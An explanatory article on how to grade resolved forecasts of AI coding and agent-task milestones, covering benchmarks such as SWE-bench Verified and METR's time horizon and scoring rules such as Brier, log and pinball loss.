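# Scoring resolved forecasts of AI coding and agent task milestones

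## What was forecast, and when does a forecast count as resolved?

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. One question concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an AI system tries to fix 500 real problems in computer programs. The best score was 55% when the survey opened, and the median forecast for 31 December 2025 was 88%. The best score by that date was 80.9%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, in which the research institute Epoch AI graded the survey. Progress was rapid, but the median forecast was still too high by about 35 of the 500 problems.

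Researchers, crowds and traders have forecast AI milestones in coding and agent tasks since 2016. Coding means writing and repairing programs. In agent tasks, an AI system works through many steps unaided, such as running a command, reading the result and trying something else. Forecasters care about coding partly because AI research is largely coding, so a system that codes well might speed up work on its successors. About half of AI Digest's survey covered tests relevant to this possibility.

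Grading old forecasts is one of the few ways to decide how much to trust new ones. Grading requires resolution criteria, the written rules for what evidence settles a question, and a resolution, the ruling on what happened. The SWE-bench question had both, but many others lack one or the other. How much that matters depends on how the forecaster worded the question.

### Four ways to put the question

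In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to forecast when AI could write readable, efficient Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system would be given only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains two versions of the question. In the fixed-probability version, respondents estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year version, other respondents estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

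Respondents were to treat a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would. A milestone can therefore be reached without anyone building the system, which makes the question fairer to forecasters but much harder to resolve.

Either version yields three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 39 tasks and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The wording of the question changes the answer a lot. Respondents given fixed probabilities said, on average, that machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task in 17 years, while those given fixed years averaged 34. Grace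 and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. That is reasonable, but it makes the headline date from these surveys partly a product of the averaging.

Another approach is to fix the date and the test and leave the score open. AI Digest, for instance, asked "What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?", and respondents answered with a percentage. The error is the difference between that percentage and the actual result. But a single percentage doesn't show how confident the respondent was. Someone who answered 60% may have been nearly certain or guessing, and the spread across 421 people doesn't measure any one person's uncertainty.

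Forecasters answer yes/no questions with a probability. AI Digest's survey included some of these questions, such as whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with at least "Medium" risk on its scale for model autonomy. That was partly a coding milestone, since OpenAI used software-engineering tests to help decide the level. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event occurs, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The Manifold market *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* divided the possible scores into six brackets, each of which works as a yes/no question about whether the best score will fall in it. In one snapshot from before the deadline, traders gave a 20% chance to the bracket from 75% to 85% and a 19% chance to a perfect score.

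### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Four benchmarks and one derived measure appear often in these forecasts.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which a human programmer has already fixed. The AI system sees the text of the issue and the code, but not the tests used to check its repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a repair counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. OpenAI made the benchmark with the original SWE-bench team, and the leaderboard is on the SWE-bench website. The score is the percentage of problems solved. Human reviewers judged that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, so a score of 80% means solving four-fifths of a set of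 mostly small Python repairs, not doing four-fifths of a software engineer's job. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OSWorld, a project led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, tests how well AI systems use an ordinary computer. Its tasks involve real web and desktop programs, and include adding page numbers to a document and duplicating slides. AI Digest counts 369 tasks, while Epoch AI counts 361. The score is the percentage of tasks the system completes.

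Cybench, which a group at Stanford University built, consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. The forecasts concern the "unguided" score, for which a system must complete each task without hints about the intermediate steps. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a forecast that misses by five points is off by two tasks.

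RE-Bench, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a level set by human experts scores 1. METR averages the scores across problems. Scores can exceed 1, but Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.82 and noticed that some respondents had forecast higher scores than that.

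METR's time horizon is the easiest measure to misread. METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the tasks take humans. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% version.

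A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone; the system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and METR suspects that an expert who knew the project would be quicker.

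Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also keeps changing the tasks used to measure the horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were still unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

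All these scores measure a whole system, not just a model. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated steps, can account for most of the difference between scores. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold.

### Settled, unsettled and overtaken

Resolution criteria must therefore specify which systems count and how many attempts they get. AI Digest accepted only pass@1 scores on SWE-bench Verified, meaning one attempt per problem, because a programmer at work cannot check five fixes against the hidden tests and pick the best. For that reason, it excluded the 71.7% score that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was running. Epoch AI, which worked with AI Digest on the grading, nonetheless lists 71.7% as the starting level for respondents who answered after the announcement.

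A forecast counts as resolved once someone with the authority to decide the outcome has applied the criteria. AI Digest decided the outcomes for its own survey, and the matching Manifold markets used its decisions. Under the rules of the RE-Bench market *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a result exactly on the boundary between two brackets counted toward the higher one. A resolution can still change afterward. Epoch AI, for example, raised its OSWorld figure after publishing its grades.

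Some questions pass their deadline without an agreed resolution. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would report a "High" risk for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that category from its framework, which left nothing to check, so the question was annulled and no forecasts on it were scored. AI Digest expected to rule a related question, about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as "yes". This looks like an ambiguous resolution in the strict sense, where informed people apply the criteria in good faith and reach different answers.

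Forecasts from the AI Impacts surveys are even harder to resolve, because the surveys named no judge. The 2016 questions have reached their ten-year mark, but whether a lab "could" have met a given milestone by then is open to dispute.

AI progress has already passed some other forecasts that are still open. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By 5 March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, already thought the forecast much too conservative. By late November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information, as cited in *AI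 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It is still unclear how far the final figure on 31 December will exceed the median, and whether a result from METR's new set of tasks can resolve a forecast that Cotra made about the old one.

Because the best score so far never falls, a question about whether it will reach a certain level by a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day, but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Anyone who counts only the resolved questions halfway through a year will therefore find too many milestones that arrived sooner than forecast. Statisticians call the missing cases censored, meaning that the milestone had not arrived by the time of scoring, so we know only that its date is later.

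### Who makes the forecasts

The AI Impacts surveys went to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six venues and collected around 250 estimates for each task. The respondents know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting. They also had no stake in being right. In 2016 AI Impacts promised confidentiality, estimated that the survey would take 12 minutes, and sent every tenth respondent $250 for completing it, regardless of accuracy.

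Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Most have no background in AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues popularised the word in the 2010s. A superforecaster's reputation, and often their paid work, depends on staying accurate. Some writers use the term more loosely. *AI forecasting in 2026* uses it for the top forecasters on any forecasting platform.

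AI Digest's 421 respondents were self-selected volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and were not a representative sample. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would beat people at every task, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Volunteers have only their reputations at stake, and those who don't appear by name on the public leaderboard risk little.

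Traders on a market lose something when they are wrong, and anyone who knows better can profit from a bad price. These incentives are stronger when the stakes are higher. The Cybench market used a sweepstakes token that offered a chance of cash prizes, so traders had less at stake than if they had bet their own savings.

Scenario writers publish a connected story about the future and leave readers to extract the predictions. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It predicted that AI systems would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. Its writers staked their reputations and the influence of their argument on the scenario. The group graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, but it put every quantitative prediction and ruling in a public spreadsheet where others can check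 them.

These groups overlap. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* records that Cotra and several of the project's staff also entered the AI Digest survey. The AI Futures Project then collaborated with AI Digest and Epoch AI on the article that graded the survey. The overlap matters little for questions resolved by a published test score, but it matters more when resolving them requires judgement.

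## How is a forecast turned into a score?

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. An obvious rule for yes/no questions rewards exaggeration. It gives forecasters the probability they assigned to what happened, so someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, or about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% earns 0.80. Because exaggerating raises the average score, the forecasts no longer reveal what people believe.

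Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if stating one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other answer. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write that in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

### Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

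Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The other term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event. Even an honest forecaster who knows the true probability should expect a score of 0.25 on a question with a 50% chance and 0.09 on one with a 10% chance.

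The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q but reports p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe.

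The two rules differ most in how they score confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The table shows the scores of forecasters who expected an event that did not happen.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

On the Brier score, a wrong forecast of 99.9% scores barely worse than a wrong forecast of 99%. On the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the score by 2.3 points if the forecast is wrong and raises it by only 0.009 if it is right. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset.

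This difference can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose ten milestones fall due and nine arrive. A bold forecaster who said 99% for all ten averages 0.098 on the Brier score, just ahead of a cautious one who said 80% for all ten and averages 0.100. On the log score, the bold forecaster averages −0.47 and the cautious one −0.36, so the cautious forecaster ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

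Metaculus chose the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts objections from critics such as Selten that the score has no lower limit and reacts strongly to small changes in a forecast. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. A US flu-forecasting contest instead set a minimum score of −10, which made the rule improper, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020). Under that rule, someone who thinks an outcome extremely unlikely gains slightly by calling it impossible.

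For small sets of AI milestones, the Brier score is usually more practical than the log score. Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer that turned out wrong would outweigh all the other forecasts in the log score. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who thought a milestone unlikely from one who ruled it out, so both scores are worth reporting where the data allow.

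Published Brier scores also come in two versions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) attributes to Brier the version that adds up the squared differences over every possible outcome, including "no". On a yes/no question this doubles the score, so a 50% forecast gets 0.5 rather than 0.25.

### Scores for numerical forecasts

When the answer is a number, the simplest measure is the absolute error, which was 7.1 points for the median SWE-bench Verified forecast (88% against an actual 80.9%). A forecast must include a range if its score is to reflect the forecaster's confidence as well. AI Digest let respondents add an 80% interval to their estimate, and Epoch AI counts 146 valid intervals among the 378 people who answered the SWE-bench question. The ends of this interval are normally the forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles. For example,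 a 90th percentile of 95 means the forecaster sees a 90% chance of a result below 95.

Pinball loss scores one percentile at a time. For a percentile at level τ (0.1 for the 10th, 0.9 for the 90th) with stated value v and outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − v) if the outcome is above the stated value, and
(1 − τ) × (v − y) if it is below.

A forecaster might give 70, 88 and 95 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for SWE-bench Verified. The 88 is the survey's median, and the other two figures are invented for illustration.

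| Percentile | Stated value | Distance from 80.9 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 70 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 50th | 88 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 3.55 |
| 90th | 95 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 1.41 |

The 90th percentile was twice as far from the outcome as the median but received less than half the penalty, because a 90th percentile is supposed to be too high most of the time. If the result had been above 95, the 90th percentile's miss would have been weighted by 0.9.

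These unequal weights give forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Raising a stated 90th percentile by one point adds 0.1 to the penalty if the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.9 if the outcome is above it. These changes balance on average when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the stated value as above it, which is what a 90th percentile means.

The three losses add up to 6.05. A more confident forecaster who gave 86, 88 and 90 would have lost 9.05, mainly because the outcome fell well below their 10th percentile of 86. Had the outcome been 88, the confident forecaster would have lost only 0.4, and the first would have lost 2.5. A narrow range therefore scores better, but only if the outcome is in or near it.

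A full probability distribution contains every percentile, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses them all. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. In other words, the forecast implies an answer to the yes/no question "will the result be at most x?" for each possible x, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of those answers. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all percentiles, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) sets out. Lower is better, and the units are those of the outcome.

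When a forecast has only three percentiles, doubling the average pinball loss gives a rough equivalent. The forecaster who gave 70, 88 and 95 scores 4.03. Someone who gave 88 with no range scores 7.1, the same as the absolute error, so giving a range would have improved the score here.

Markets often split a numerical question into brackets, as the Cybench market did. The ranked probability score adds up a Brier score for each boundary between brackets, so a trader who bet on the bracket next to the right one scores better than one who bet on a distant bracket. The ordinary Brier and log scores give no credit for a near miss.

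Researchers disagree about whether near misses deserve credit. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The wide forecast gets the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it gave slightly more probability to 190. The narrower forecast does better on a percentile-based approximation to the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was generally closer. Bracher and colleagues argue that closeness matters more to someone planning hospital beds. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near a forecast's median even if the forecast gave them little probability.

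The same paper points out that changing the scale can change which of two forecasts gets the better CRPS, but not which gets the better log score. This matters for METR's time horizon. Suppose one person forecasts a time horizon of 10 hours, another forecasts 40 hours, and the result is 22. The lower forecast is closer in hours, missing by 12 rather than 18, but the higher forecast is closer in doublings, missing by 0.86 rather than 1.14. Doublings seem the fairer scale because forecasters usually think about time horizons that way, but whoever does the scoring should choose the scale before seeing the result.

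### From survey dates to a probability

Scoring forecasts from the AI Impacts surveys takes another step. A respondent to a fixed-probability question gives three dates, and someone checking the forecast a few years later has to work out what probability those dates imply for the day of the check.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) evaluated the forecasts about 6.5 years after the survey but scored them at 5.5 years. Levermore reasoned that a system that existed by early 2023 had already been "feasible", in the survey's sense, a year earlier. When 5.5 years fell between two forecast dates, Levermore used the lower probability. For example, if the median answers gave a milestone a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, Levermore treated the forecast as 10%.

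Drawing a straight line between the two points gives a different answer. The checking date is 2.5 years into a seven-year gap, so the probability is

10% + (2.5 ÷ 7) × 40% ≈ 24%.

If the milestone had arrived, the Brier score would be 0.57 with the straight line and 0.81 with rounding. If it had not, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.01. Rounding makes forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than they did, so it worsens their scores when milestones arrive and improves them when milestones don't. If 24% was the respondents' real belief, rounding adds about 0.02 to the expected score, which is the (p − q)² term from the Brier derivation. Levermore acknowledges the distortion and recommends estimating the full distribution instead.

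Using a straight line is an assumption, but it makes little difference in this example. A gamma curve, the type that AI Impacts uses, also gives about 24% at 5.5 years when it passes through the same two points. The choice matters more when the checking date comes before the respondent's first date or after the last, because there is then a known point on only one side. Levermore counted milestones whose 10% date had not yet arrived as 10% forecasts, which makes respondents look more optimistic than they were. Fixed-year answers don't need a curve if the check falls on one of the years in the question. For example, a probability given in 2016 for "within 10 years" can be scored directly in 2026.

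### Fitted curves and combined answers

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much such choices affect the results of the 2023 survey. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. AI Impacts chose the curve that minimised the squared gaps in probability. That method gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%, so it sometimes fits two points well and the third poorly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

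When Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the survey's combined forecast barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. A poor fit still matters to anyone who wants to score individual respondents.

The method of combining respondents' forecasts matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. In all six examples Adamczewski plots, the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later. A minority who expect a milestone soon raise the early mean, and a minority who expect it very late or never lower the later mean.

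The table compares the published approach with Adamczewski's preferred one. "Tasks" means that machines outdo people at every task, and "occupations" means that machines could take over every occupation.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

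The last row changes several things at once, so the table does not isolate the effect of the median. Adamczewski also has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Another option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1.0%. The ordinary mean is close to 5% in both cases. The geometric mean breaks down in this survey because so many curves reach 0% or 100%.

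The early years matter most for scoring because they are the only ones anyone can check so far. If Adamczewski's pattern holds for coding milestones, the mean will make the same respondents look more optimistic than the median will. They will then score better under the mean than under the median if the milestones have arrived, and worse if they haven't.

Scoring a combined forecast is also different from scoring the individual forecasters. If one person says 10%, another says 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41, but their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score of a mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, so a good score for a group of experts' mean forecast is weak evidence that a typical expert in the group forecasts well.

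### Choosing a baseline

A Brier score of 0.2 means little without something to compare it with. Answering 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, so a forecaster who scores worse than that would have done better by always saying 50%. Picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

Beating 0.25 takes little skill if most milestones on the list fail to arrive. If three in ten arrive, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21 without knowing anything about individual milestones. This base rate is a tougher comparison, but it is somewhat unfair if it comes from the same questions, since nobody knew in advance how many milestones would arrive. A rate from an earlier set of similar questions is fairer. For numerical questions, Metaculus uses a flat distribution across the range of possible answers as its baseline. The question writer chooses that range, and a needlessly wide one makes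 the baseline easy to beat.

Benchmark forecasts need a baseline that accounts for the trend. The simplest baseline assumes that the current score will not change, and a better one extends recent progress to the deadline. Gneiting and Raftery describe a skill score that compares a forecast with the baseline. A perfect forecast gets 1, one as good as the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. For absolute errors, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's.

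On the SWE-bench question, the median forecast's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. A no-change forecast from the 55% score at the survey's opening missed by 25.9 points, which gives the median forecast a skill score of 0.73. A no-change forecast from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced during the survey missed by 9.2 points, which lowers the skill score to 0.23. Only respondents who answered late had seen the higher figure, so a fair comparison would use the baseline available on the day each respondent answered.

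Other forecasters can also serve as the baseline. Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, which largely removes the effect of difficulty, since a hard question tends to lower everyone's log score. But a positive score shows only that a forecaster did better on average than the other participants, who may all have been badly wrong.

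Comparisons between forecasters are most reliable when everyone has answered the same questions. ForecastBench is a public leaderboard that scores forecasts on questions from markets and databases. According to Epoch AI, it adjusts for question difficulty and converts the Brier score to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% matches an uninformed guess. No similar adjustment exists for comparing AI Impacts' milestones with AI Digest's benchmarks, so a better raw score on one set doesn't show that its forecasters were better.

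### Forecasts that change over time

AI Digest's respondents each answered once, but market prices and platform forecasts can change until the question closes. Metaculus scores the forecast at every moment and averages the scores, so a forecast held for two days counts twice as much as one held for one day.

When a market's price changes over the life of a question, the scores should be averaged over time, not the prices. Suppose the market price of a yes/no question stays at 20% for nine months and at 95% for the last three, and the answer is yes. The Brier scores for the two periods are 0.64 and 0.0025, and their time-weighted average is 0.48. Averaging the prices first would give about 39% and a score of 0.38, which makes the market look better than it was for most of the year.

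Questions that can end early need another rule. If a system passes a benchmark threshold in March, a question due to close in December resolves at once. Averaging only over the months before March would give those months too much weight. If only a yes can end the question early, forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached. Metaculus therefore keeps the original closing date in the calculation and awards zero points for each day after an early resolution. Forecasters who were right sometimes complain that this makes their scores small.

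Time-averaging suits a platform that wants people to keep their forecasts current. It is less suitable for judging foresight, because a forecaster can score well by reacting quickly to each new model. A snapshot at a fixed point, such as one year before the deadline, is a better measure of foresight. It is also the only fair way to compare a market with a survey that people answered once. For that comparison, the market snapshot should come from the dates when the survey was open.

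## How can one tell whether forecasters were too slow or too fast?

Two groups can have the same Brier score even if one expected every milestone too late and the other expected every milestone too soon, because squaring an error removes its sign. Absolute errors have no sign either. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% was 7.1 points above the actual 80.9%. A forecast of 73.8% would have had the same absolute error, but it would have been too slow, meaning it predicted less progress than occurred, while the median forecast was too fast. The difference matters when adjusting new forecasts, because only a consistent error in one direction is a reason to move them all earlier or later.

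### Signed error

For benchmark scores, the signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecaster was too slow. AI Digest's median forecast was off by −7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and by +20 on Cybench, where Epoch AI gives the forecast as 62% and the result as 82%. The two signed errors average +6.5 points, but the average absolute error is 13.6. Reporting only the signed average would make the forecasts look much more accurate than they were.

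Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but up to 88 points too high. On a nearly solved benchmark, any large error will therefore make forecasters look too fast.

When the forecast is a date, the error is in months and its sign has the opposite meaning, because a milestone that arrives after its forecast date means the forecaster was too fast. *AI 2027*'s prediction for SWE-bench Verified, due by the middle of 2025, had still not come true at the end of the year. By then it was at least six months too fast, but the full error was still unknown. Six months is a big error for a forecast published in April 2025 but would be a small one for a forecast made ten years ahead. A ratio accounts for this difference better, and the AI Futures Project grades its scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace.

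Averaging errors in dates can also mislead, because the wait for a milestone can be much longer than expected but cannot be less than zero. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited, and a forecaster correctly puts the median at 10 years. The average wait is then 14.4 years, so over many such milestones the forecaster would appear to be 4.4 years too fast. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of over- and underprediction. Counting how many outcomes fall on each side of the median avoids this problem, since half should fall on each side whatever the shape of the distribution.

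### Outcome percentiles

The outcome percentile is the share of a forecaster's distribution that lies below the actual result. The invented forecaster who gave 70, 88 and 95 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for SWE-bench Verified would have an outcome percentile of about 34, because the actual result, 80.9, is roughly three-fifths of the way from 70 to 88. This one result is weak evidence that the forecaster tends to overestimate progress, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 34 or lower about a third of the time.

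If a forecaster is calibrated, the result should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile one time in ten, below the 20th two times in ten, and so on. Over many questions, the outcome percentiles should therefore be uniform, with as many between 0 and 10 as between 50 and 60. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes this uniformity as a minimal requirement for useful probabilistic forecasts.

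According to Bosse and colleagues, a triangular histogram of the percentiles, with outcomes piled up toward one end, usually means the forecasts were biased. A U shape means they were too narrow, so results kept landing in the tails, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. A pile of low percentiles means forecasters were too fast if they were predicting benchmark scores but too slow if they were predicting dates, so anyone who pools the two must first reverse one set of percentiles.

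The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test for uniformity, measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of outcomes below any percentile. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed about 41 percentage points with ten independent questions, or about 24 with thirty. Badly biased forecasters can therefore pass the test when there are few questions.

Forecasters who were neither too slow nor too fast can also fail the test by being overconfident. The average outcome percentile is a more direct measure of whether they were too slow or too fast. For a perfect forecaster with ten independent questions, it will fall between 32 and 68 about 95% of the time. Pooling questions can still hide a bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no bias across all questions but opposite biases in different categories.

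### The rescaling test

A scorer can also multiply every predicted time to a milestone by the same factor and see whether the score improves. The forecasters were too fast if longer times score better, and too slow if shorter times do. Levermore lengthened and shortened the times in the 2016 AI Impacts survey by factors of 1.2 and 1.5, and every change made the score worse.

The table applies a factor of 1.5 to the earlier example of a milestone with a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, checked after 5.5 years. The probabilities come from a straight line between those two points.

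| Version | 10% date | 50% date | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier score if reached | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | 2 years | 6.7 years | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| As given | 3 years | 10 years | 24% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Stretched | 4.5 years | 15 years | 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 |

A single milestone always favours shrinking if it has arrived and stretching if it hasn't. Only a long list that includes both kinds of milestone can favour a factor near 1. The best factor also measures the size of the bias, which a uniformity test does not.

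Levermore's rounding rule makes the test coarser. Under that rule, all three versions in the table count as 10% forecasts and get the same score, so a milestone affects the result only if rescaling moves one of its dates past the checking date. The test also assumes that one factor suits every milestone. If forecasters were too slow about coding and too fast about robotics, the best factor could be close to 1.

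Scoring forecasts early tests only the early part of each forecast. A forecaster whose median dates are right but whose ranges are too wide will have given too much probability to early arrival. Lengthening the predicted waits would improve that forecaster's score, even though the fault was too much uncertainty.

### Why early arrivals mislead

All of these measures fail if the scorer includes only milestones that have already arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, and these probabilities are right. The median date for every milestone is five years away. The table shows what a scorer should expect to find at different times.

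| Time of check | Milestones reached | Share reached before the median date | Average arrival compared with the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 100% | 4.5 years early |
| 3 years | 3 | 100% | 3.5 years early |
| 5 years | 5 | 100% | 2.5 years early |
| 7 years | 7 | 71% | 1.5 years early |
| 10 years | 10 | 50% | On time |

At three years, every milestone that has arrived necessarily came before its median date, and the average outcome percentile is 15. A scorer who looks only at those three milestones would wrongly conclude that a perfect forecaster was far too slow, and adding more milestones would make that conclusion look more certain.

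Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, encountered this problem with 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. But forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even using the lowest probability consistent with each forecast, nearly six of those 11 were expected to resolve, and only four had. The full list was therefore weak evidence that forecasters were too fast. Dillon hesitated to rely on this, partly because one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved.

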